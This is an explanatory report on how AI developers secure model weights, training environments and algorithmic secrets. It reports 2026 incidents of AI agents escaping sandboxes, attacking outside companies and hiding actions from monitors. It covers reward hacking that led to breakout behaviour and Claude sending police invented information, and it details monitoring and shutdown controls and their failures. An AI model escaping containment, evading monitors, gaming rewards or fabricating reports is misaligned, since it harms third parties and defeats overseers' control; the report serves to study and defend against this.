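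The most informative later account is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes how the company rebuilt its research environments in the weeks after a failure in July 2026. OpenAI's own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from an environment in which OpenAI was testing them. Most of the changes concern isolating code that models write, but some also affect people. OpenAI removed shared services that might have been vulnerable and reduced "standing privileges", meaning permissions that a person or program holds all the time.

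Two years earlier, OpenAI had written that permissions for sensitive resources expired. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one covered only resources that OpenAI classed as sensitive, and some of the standing privileges may have belonged to programs rather than people. Still, the later work shows that by 2026 expiring permissions did not cover every important resource. A service that many projects share can be a risk even if it holds no model weights, because an intruder may be able to use it to reach a system that does.

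OpenAI also said it had designed the new network controls so that taking over a single job or supporting service would not be enough to give an intruder unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. A list of approved destinations can't guarantee this by itself, because a service that is allowed to contact the internet can pass on traffic from a program that isn't. The rebuilding delayed OpenAI's research and came at what the company called great cost. On 18 August 2026, a significant number of jobs were still on hold until staff could move them to the new environments.

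### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic described its own controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 was that capable and applied the protections as a precaution. They included more than 100 new security controls, and 5.2 per cent of the company's employees worked in security or related roles.

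A researcher who wants to access model weights at Anthropic goes through much the same process as one at OpenAI. Under what the company calls two-party control, the researcher has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. The key gives some protection if an intruder takes over an account that is already signed in, because the intruder would need it to make a request. The stated reason gives the second person something to question and leaves a record that investigators can later compare with what the researcher did.

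Anthropic also planned to reduce the number of requests. According to the version history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company's plans in October 2024 included research tools that did not need direct access to the weights. A researcher could then use a tool to take a measurement without having the file. This may help more than a stricter approval process, because approvers who see only a few requests can examine each one properly. The plans also included fake model weights as bait. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open such a file, so an attempt to open one is a strong sign of an intruder.

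For code related to model weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic required extra reviews of some changes, named the teams responsible for critical parts and made programmers sign their changes cryptographically. A signature shows whose key was used to sign a change and whether anyone has altered the change since, but a signed change can still be harmful. Anthropic also used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but a flaw in Claude could make the reviews less reliable.

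Like OpenAI, Anthropic had exceptions to its controls. Its plans for improving the controls began with resolving and reducing "exceptions and bypasses", and it wanted better figures on whether staff were resolving them on time. It published none of these figures.

### Which insiders the standard covers

The ASL-3 security standard aims to make Anthropic highly protected against most attackers who try to steal weights. It covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state-sponsored attacks that are not aimed at Anthropic in particular. It does not cover states that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated" insiders.

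The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading, because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider has permanent access to the systems that process model weights or can ask for temporary access. A basic insider has neither kind of access. A researcher who follows the approval process is therefore a sophisticated insider, however little they know about espionage. Two-party control still applies to them, but Anthropic did not claim that its controls were strong enough to stop them.

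This exclusion was new. According to Anthropic's version history, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until 14 May 2025. The company then excluded both sophisticated insiders and those working for a state from the standard, which it activated the same month. It called the change a minor revision. The change may have been minor in that it weakened no controls, but Anthropic no longer promised to protect the weights from the employees best placed to steal them.

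The change also makes it harder to compare ASL-3 with RAND's SL3, which does cover insiders with real access. Attack Surface AI rates security at frontier AI companies in general as broadly equivalent to SL3. That rating seems generous for Anthropic's protection against insiders in 2025, because the company's own standard did not require as much.

The standard's coverage of corporate spies has also led to a dispute. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that this category includes espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all run large cloud computing services. If a developer rents computers from one of them, a dishonest employee there may be able to reach the machines without going through the developer's approval process.

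According to its 2025 report, Anthropic required partners that run its models to have equivalent controls, including multi-party code review, protection against insiders and logs for auditors. These controls should help against one dishonest employee at a partner, but they are weak protection if the partner's management is behind a theft. Hardware that keeps data encrypted while a chip is using it could reduce the need to trust the partner.

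Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt somewhat similar standards within a few months. Such frameworks, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, link stronger protection to more capable models. Two companies with similar frameworks may still differ greatly in how many people can open the weights and how often approvers refuse requests, and those differences matter more for preventing theft.

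### Limits on outbound speed

In 2024, OpenAI described an approved list that limits where data may go. Anthropic's 2025 controls also limit how much data can leave its secure environments at once. Anthropic described this limit as less common than its other measures, most of which follow the practice of other security-conscious organisations.

The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection in bits per second. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. A 100-kilobyte research note, long enough to explain a new training method in detail, takes up 800,000 bits.

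| Outbound limit | Time to copy the model | Time to copy the note |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | about 13 minutes | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 100 megabits per second | about 22 hours | less than a hundredth of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | about 93 days | less than a second |

The times for the model assume that the developer stores each parameter in one byte. They would double at two bytes and halve at half a byte. They also assume that the limit applies to all outgoing traffic combined. If it applied to each connection separately, a thief using ten connections at 1 megabit per second each would need only about nine days.

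Even at the lowest speed in the table, the limit helps only if defenders notice the theft. At 1 megabit per second, a thief could take almost four terabytes in a year, or nearly four copies of this model. Linwei Ding and the SolarWinds intruders went undetected for about a year, so a speed limit would have done little against them unless staff were also examining what data left and where it went.

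Ordinary work needs some of the same capacity. A limit of 1 megabit per second allows almost 11 gigabytes a day, which is a lot of text but very little for a team that needs to move images or datasets. If the developer sets the limit at 100 megabits per second, a thief who uses only a twentieth of it can take the model in under three weeks, and the extra traffic may look like a normal busy period. The developer therefore has to know its normal traffic before it can set a low limit.

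Anthropic found that limiting the speed of outgoing data forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks. It called the controls preliminary. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that even an intruder who had already compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to remove weights before anyone noticed. This implies that the limits were not yet that low in May 2025. Anthropic did not publish the speeds it allowed.

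The limit makes no practical difference for the research note. Even at a thousandth of the lowest speed in the table, someone could copy the note out in about 13 minutes, and the connection would be too slow for anyone to do much work.

### Isolated networks and later promises

The strictest outbound limit is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks, so an intruder can't send weights out over the internet. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on such networks and that its limits on outbound speed were a step towards this. Air-gapping would hinder research, because staff could no longer download a software library or check a result from home in the usual way.

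In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of exploring what its work would look like under extreme security. *Previous goals*, the company's archive of its safety targets, records that one idea was to simulate isolated networks on a very small scale, with a few tightly limited remote connections, and measure how much less productive people would be. In May, after initial discussions, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that the people involved could work on a wider set of security improvements.

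By 19 October Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running jobs in them to find out how much the restrictions would reduce productivity. It wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had broadly achieved the goal, although it had given physical security less attention than intended. It planned to move some inference systems, which run finished models, into isolated environments soon. Inference should be easier to isolate than research, because a system that only answers questions needs fewer connections than researchers trying out new ideas. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of the effect on productivity or say whether the prototypes had changed its view of isolating everything else.

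The company aims to achieve a "strong majority" of its wider set of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own. These goals cover a weakness that limits on network speed don't address, since someone could take data out of a building by removing a storage drive.

Anthropic now formally promises less than it recommends. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It says the industry will probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, or automate the work of top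 research teams. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own, because careful developers might fall behind and leave the least careful ones to set the pace.

The recommendations are much stricter about insiders than the 2025 standard was. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate top research teams, a developer should be able to show that even employees with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. That would require controls on employees and contractors, including the chief executive. The approval systems described here would need changes to meet this requirement, because a chief executive can pressure approvers, replace them or order an exception. Someone outside the chief executive's control would have to hold part of the authority, or at least see the records.

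By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including its own AI systems. These searches could catch a researcher who has every necessary approval but copies far more than the stated reason requires.

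## How is a model in training kept inside its environment?

Anthropic includes its own AI systems among the insiders it wants to watch because a model in training can now do much of what a human intruder would do. Developers train and test their newest models as agents, which work through a task in many steps by writing code, running it and choosing the next step from the result. These agents run on the developer's own computers, whose networks also connect to research code, passwords and model weights. The training environment therefore needs defences against attack from inside as well as outside.

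Models in the training environment are often less restrained than the ones customers use. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. Others, such as the helpful-only versions that staff use for safety evaluations, lack some safeguards by design.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests as unusually likely to produce unauthorised actions, because they favour persistence in getting around obstacles and testers run them many thousands of times. Suppose a model tries to leave its sandbox, the isolated space where its code runs, in one of every thousand runs on average. There is then a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one attempt in 5,000 runs, but a trial of 50 runs would probably show none.

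### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 agents from at least three developers reached outside systems without authorisation during tests. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face attack, on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three intrusions, on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models, and that same week Meta disclosed an intrusion by one of its models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

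Some developers were slow to notice. OpenAI's agents were in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Anthropic's earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the company began checking its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that nothing suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

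AISI noticed much sooner. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute's evaluation began on 25 July, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

The July attack also affected OpenAI's own systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference that the agents "took control of a large part of OpenAI". This is one critic's summary, but an agent with that much control could reach whatever a human intruder could.

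### What OpenAI required in August

Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then went through the remaining jobs one at a time. On 18 August it described the stronger requirements it had begun to put in place.

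OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any job that runs untrusted code, including code written by a model. A sandbox is meant to limit a program to the files and connections that the developer has given it, but a flaw in the sandbox's own software can let the program out. The rule also covers software that a model's output could compromise, such as a program that has to open files the model produced in order to score its answers.

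Network restrictions are a further barrier if a sandbox fails. OpenAI separated riskier jobs from the internet, with controls that a single compromise should not defeat. It also cut shared services and standing privileges for both agents and staff. A shared service can connect agents that are supposed to be working separately.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had covered internal use of frontier models and their main training runs but not every run with tools. Simple detectors now check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

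OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for up to an hour after the detection, even if both targets are met.

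An hour is too short to steal a large model over a slow connection, but it is long enough to send out research documents or attack another company. Monitoring at this speed therefore needs to be combined with a working network barrier.

The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, though OpenAI said that the figure varies a lot between jobs. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring during tests with tools and during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. For Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, the requirement covers all use with tools.

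OpenAI placed Astra under stricter controls because of its hacking ability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls.

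OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned run and many Astra jobs were still on hold. The company was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which is sensible because the new controls would otherwise delay research that might reduce the need for them.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to a pause once a model reached the Critical level. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its own post names the attack as one of two developments behind the work. A pause is easier to predict when it follows from a written rule than when it follows from bad publicity.

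### The September failure

OpenAI's new controls failed less than five weeks later. On 20 September, a model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during a training run. *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (Forkast, 2026) reports that monitoring flagged the incident within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown system did not work. OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026).

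The detection was therefore well within OpenAI's target, but the response was much too slow. If the flag counted as a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should have paused the run within half an hour even without the automatic shutdown, unless they could show that it was a false alarm. The incident also casts doubt on the network design, since one wrong setting was apparently enough to give a model some access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) described the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack as insufficient.

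OpenAI again paused its top training work for 11 days, until 1 October, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*. During the pause, OpenAI improved its monitoring and shutdown systems and had its own agents attack its defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, those agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found.

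Monitoring can also have flaws. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

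### What Anthropic halted and changed

Anthropic began strengthening its defences in April 2026, before any of the disclosures. It had concluded that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its use of agents had outgrown its access controls. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer.

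As part of this effort, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, and retired some shared services. These measures also help against human thieves. It is a little surprising that the default block still had to be done in 2026, given how strongly Anthropic stressed limiting what leaves the network in its 2025 report.

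The work in April largely left out evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. Anthropic monitored some risky evaluations live, but generally it only had automated systems review a sample of the records afterwards. It admitted that it had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. All three incidents it disclosed in July happened in an outside company's environment where someone had left internet access open by mistake.

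After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It built an automated classifier to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than waiting for staff to respond to an alert, but every false alarm ends a legitimate test.

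Anthropic also searched the records of its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox software to reach an outside system. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to harm outside the sandbox. It moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and then resumed them.

Anthropic stopped the higher-risk parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, becoming the second of the leading developers to reveal a training pause (Nolan, 2026). It then added a similar classifier to the training. If a model scores badly only when the classifier catches misconduct, training may favour misconduct that the classifier misses. Anthropic said it had modified the classifier to avoid this, but did not explain how.

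By 31 August most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk parts were still waiting for manual review, and others needed an updated classifier. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections outside formal training and testing.

### New duties for outside testers

Developers give unreleased models to outside organisations because independent tests are more credible than their own. In effect, this extends the training environment to computers the developer doesn't run. Anthropic therefore asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

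| Practice | What the tester should do | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Use a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model's own interface, and keep the access keys outside it | An open internet connection |
| Checks in advance | Verify the settings before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision | Wrong settings and unknown flaws |
| Solvable tasks | Confirm that the model can complete the task by permitted means | A model looking for other ways to finish |
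| Explicit limits | State the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries as instructions | Confusion about what the test allows |
| Live monitoring | Watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if it breaks the limits | Discovery weeks later |

The practices cover cybersecurity tests that partners run on their own systems, and Anthropic says it also follows them internally. They do not apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards. Anthropic resumed outside evaluations on these terms, but its post doesn't describe any inspections to confirm that testers comply.

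Checking the settings before each test would probably have prevented some of the incidents. A wrong setting in an environment that should have been closed let OpenAI's models reach the internet during tests by Irregular, a security company. Meta also attributed its incident to an error by an independent testing company.

The AISI case is harder because the institute deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. Its instructions listed some systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet, and AISI considers this a possible cause of what happened. Anthropic still allows exceptions for such tests, provided the tester and the company can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits.

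OpenAI has made similar but less detailed commitments. On 4 August it promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, how it decides on requests for internet access, and when testers must report an incident. Three days later it said it would recommend security controls to testers.

### Practice tasks that reward cheating

A developer can also try to make a model less likely to look for a way out. In reinforcement learning, a model may get a high score on a badly designed practice task by fooling the scoring system instead of doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. Anthropic says that such tasks, and tasks that cannot be solved honestly, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour.

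Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 real practice tasks that models had cheated on or that reviewers had found vulnerable to cheating. It then put the model into simulations based partly on the 2026 incidents, in which another AI system imitated the results of the model's actions. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems. The same model before this extra training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

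Comparing the model with its earlier version gives good evidence that the tasks caused the change. However, Anthropic chose only flawed tasks, so the experiment does not measure how much harm a few flawed tasks do in a normal mixture. Anthropic also does not think cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour.

Removing the bad tasks has been slow and incomplete. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its practice tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system that manages them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use for problems such as reward hacking or faulty settings, and put them back only after repair. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In a follow-up in September, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and that improving monitoring becomes harder as models advance. These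 limits are a good reason to keep strong barriers even around a model that seems well behaved.

### Packages, web access and possible ways out

An agent that can reach nothing outside its sandbox is easier to contain but harder to train for useful work. Programming tasks often need packages, which are ready-made software downloaded from public collections, and research tasks need web pages. Many people asked why OpenAI did not simply disconnect its models. An OpenAI security engineer replied anonymously in September that training requires many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

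Each permitted service is a possible way out, because it may contain a flaw or be misconfigured. If each service independently has a 1 per cent chance of offering a usable route, the chance of at least one route is about 5 per cent with five services and about 18 per cent with 20. A developer can lower the risk by copying packages and web pages into a closed store in advance, so that agents never fetch them over a live connection.

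On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had removed live internet access from all training of its frontier models, which now use an "offline world" of saved and indexed pages. Agents can still use browsers and other software there, but can communicate only with authorised agents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

The saved web removes a legitimate reason to connect to the internet, but the developer still has to block the connection. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that the model in the September incident had found a way out of this offline environment. Constantin reports that full isolation is not yet possible, because tests need some outside links to run and to let people monitor them, which is one of the main safeguards.

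Anthropic made a similar change on 9 October, after finding more unauthorised actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. It restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring was reliable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the actions' effects as minimal and much less severe than those of the earlier incidents. In one case, Claude sent the police a tip containing invented information, and the tip was marked as spam, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. An agent can do this kind of harm through an ordinary web form, without escaping its environment.

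Anthropic said its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in tests. That is a minimum requirement, since the company already knew what those cases looked like. It also moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others, so it now has less information about how its models behave on the real web.

This loss of information is the strongest objection to offline testing. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* reports that Anthropic considers complex web research hard to simulate faithfully. Unlike live services, saved pages do not change in response to an agent's actions, so a model might behave well offline but badly once customers connect it to the internet. AISI allowed internet access for a related reason, and a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for a real attacker. The objection is weaker for most training, because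 a developer can safely repeat a practice task thousands of times offline and use the live web only for a few closely watched tests.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the security benefit would justify this burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI's milder change restricts what models can reach but lets researchers keep working remotely. OpenAI intends to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said how good they would have to be.

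## How are algorithmic secrets kept to those who need to know, and at what cost?

The ideas behind a model are in code, slides, chat messages and people's memories, and colleagues have to share some of them to do their work. Cutting a training cluster off from the internet does little to protect a method that a researcher can explain in conversation, so a developer that wants to keep an idea secret has to decide who may learn it. The most detailed public guide is the RAND study of algorithmic secrets that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published on 20 July 2026. It sets out five levels of protection, matched to the same classes of attacker as RAND's levels for model weights.

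### What makes a secret hard to guard

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide algorithmic secrets into three kinds, according to when developers use them. Training-time secrets include new network designs, better ways to clean data, and scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. Post-training secrets improve a model cheaply after its main training, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does. Inference and deployment secrets make a finished model faster, cheaper to run or better at answering. Quantisation, for example, stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

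RAND also looks at four properties of a secret, because the kind of secret is a poor guide to how hard it is to protect. Size matters because one person can memorise a tuning trick of a few sentences, but not a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. Access is how many people need the secret to do their jobs. Medium is where the secret is held, such as in a document, a program or someone's head, which determines how a spy would try to get it. Observability is how much outsiders can work out from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign, whereas anyone who used the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, could see the basic idea.

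These properties can make a secret easier to protect in one way and harder in another. A large training system is hard to carry off, but hundreds of engineers may need to work on it. Only five people may need to know a small trick, but any of them could reveal it in a minute. The same secret can also exist in several media at once. If a training recipe is in a code repository, an internal report and its inventors' memories, locking down only the repository leaves it exposed in the other two. For this reason, RAND does not match particular defences to particular kinds of secret.

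The most valuable secrets can be hard to defend. For example, the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the network design that most language models use, is a compact idea. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an insight like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

### Why human channels worry the experts most

RAND consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten completed worksheets in their own time. RAND also interviewed eight experts individually. Participants judged which classes of attacker could carry out each attack and how well different measures would stop it. RAND converted their yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5, compared the strength of the attacks with that of the defences, and adjusted its security levels where the two did not match.

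The result is a list of 44 attack vectors, 38 of which come from RAND's 2024 study of model weights. The six new ones are:

- former employees who take knowledge with them
- elicitation, in which someone draws out a secret through seemingly innocent conversation
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- shoulder surfing, or reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- planted training data that makes a model reveal secrets later

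Only the last of these requires interfering with a computer system. Prosecutors say an OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in a meeting room, which would be surveillance by an insider if the allegation is true.

Participants consistently rated human intelligence, meaning spying through people, as the threat that most needed attention. They worried about bribery and planted job candidates, but also about well-meaning employees who say too much at conferences. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret. People who change jobs may not realise that something they know belongs to their old company.

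The experts thought that even amateurs could carry out many of these attacks by exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. RAND also cites a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute, in which testers tried to get sensitive information at 46 companies just by looking around. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment is old and did not focus on AI developers, but open-plan offices and visible screens are still common.

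The finding about human channels is plausible, but it comes from a small panel of mostly security specialists. RAND lists four security engineers, four security leaders, three experts on human intelligence and three on hardware, but only one expert on AI research and one on AI safety. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix does not contain them, so outsiders can't check how much more the panel worried about people than about software.

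### Compartments, level by level

RAND's main recommendation is to divide secrets into compartments, each with its own list of people and systems that may use it. This limits what an intruder can learn from one break-in and reduces the number of people who know everything. Each developer has to choose its own boundaries. It might separate network designs from methods of processing data, for example, or general improvements from techniques specific to dangerous abilities.

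Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that needs much less computing power than its competitors use. Dr Chen, who works on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data, but not the recipe itself.

At level 1, the company has ordinary security, such as encrypted messages and multi-factor login, but no compartments. Dr Chen opens the training team's repository and reads the whole recipe. Any other employee could do the same, and so could a thief who took over any employee's account.

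Level 2 introduces an informal need-to-know rule. The training team restricts its repository, so Dr Chen asks her manager for help. The manager contacts the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the recipe behaves with different data. This takes little effort, and RAND thinks many developers may already have taken the Level 2 measures. However, the rule depends on managers' judgement, and a busy team leader may find it easier to forward the full document than to write a summary.

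At level 3, the company gives each compartment a meaningless codeword, such as ALPINE for the training team and SUMMIT for the data team. A formal list names the people who may access each compartment, and the login system enforces the list. Staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment. Files carry labels that the computer can act on, for example by refusing to copy a file to unapproved cloud storage. A summary table in the RAND report places authorisation lists at level 2, but the report's detailed descriptions place them at level 3.

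Someone cleared for ALPINE now has to write a version of the answer that reveals none of the recipe's techniques, and send it to Dr Chen through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. Alerts for new connections may be a nuisance, but they make it harder for an insider to collect material from many compartments unnoticed.

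Level 4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files. Two people from ALPINE must approve Dr Chen's request, and her copy of the summary carries a unique mark so the company can trace a leak. Her computer also tracks any documents she derives from the summary and limits where she can send them. The company may plant slightly false versions of a recipe, called canary traps, to identify a leaker.

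For the most sensitive secrets, level 4 also requires two people to take part before anyone gets access. This works better for a large file than for a short idea. A file's key can be split so that both people are needed to open it, but after they read a one-page method together, either of them can repeat it alone.

At level 5, the ALPINE and SUMMIT teams work at isolated sites, and nobody may work in two top compartments at once. Someone who moves between compartments may have a cooling-off period first. Dr Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who are not cleared for the technical content, two ALPINE researchers write the summary, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then transfer the summary on a storage device at a set handover point. A foreign intelligence service would have to recruit someone in each compartment or break into each site,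 so its costs would rise with the number of compartments.

The example illustrates the logic of the levels, but it is not evidence of how well they work. RAND does not compare leaks at companies with different systems, and this would be hard because companies may never discover their leaks. The higher levels also control documents better than they control what people remember, so Dr Chen could still tell a friend about the summary, whatever marks her copy carries.

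### "Tenting" at OpenAI

The best-known reported case of compartments at an AI developer is OpenAI's "information tenting". In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that staff could learn about a project only if the company had cleared them for it. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the practice separated code, data and even conversations between teams. The article also said that OpenAI used fingerprint scans for sensitive areas and kept some systems on isolated networks.

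McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* dates the changes at OpenAI to the summer of 2024. During the development of o1, a reasoning model codenamed Strawberry, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office spaces. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes even senior staff as walled off from one another, depending on the project.

OpenAI's project-by-project clearance resembles RAND's level 3, and some of its physical measures belong to level 4. But each level includes everything below it, and the reports describe only a few measures, so they don't establish which level OpenAI had reached. The tents may also have covered only a few important projects, while many other methods stayed open to anyone who could read the company's shared code repository.

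At first the tents seem to have been too rigid. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", and that the company later began giving people access to the particular things they needed. The summary that Dr Chen receives is a similar compromise, because it answers her question without giving her access to the whole project. But whoever writes it has to understand the secret well enough to know what to leave out.

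Several outlets reported these details, but they all relied on the same Financial Times article, so they don't independently confirm them. OpenAI's own comments suggest that it made real changes, but don't confirm how tenting worked or how many projects it covered.

### How much does a shorter list help?

Developers want fewer people to know a secret because each additional person makes a leak more likely. If *n* people know the secret and each has the same chance *p* of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

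If each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it within a year, a secret that 400 people know has a 33 per cent chance of leaking in that time, compared with 3.9 per cent if only 40 people know it. The 0.1 per cent is an illustration, not a measured rate, so the table also gives results for rates ten times lower and ten times higher.

| People who know the secret | 0.01% chance each | 0.1% chance each | 1% chance each |
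|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 33% |
| 400 | 3.9% | 33% | 98% |
| 4,000 | 33% | 98% | almost 100% |

A modest cut to a very long access list achieves little. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, going from 4,000 people to 2,000 lowers the yearly chance of a leak only from 98 to 86 per cent. The table also shows that making each person ten times less likely to leak reduces the risk about as much as removing nine people in ten from the list. Training staff to recognise elicitation, or reminding them of their obligations when they leave, might therefore be a better first step than building compartments.

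Splitting a secret can help even more. Suppose a recipe has two halves, 20 people know each half, and nobody knows both. Each half has about a 2 per cent chance of leaking in a year, so the chance that both leak is about 0.04 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent when all 40 people know everything. This comparison overstates the benefit of splitting, because half a recipe may still be useful to a rival, and a spy who gets one half will probably look for the other.

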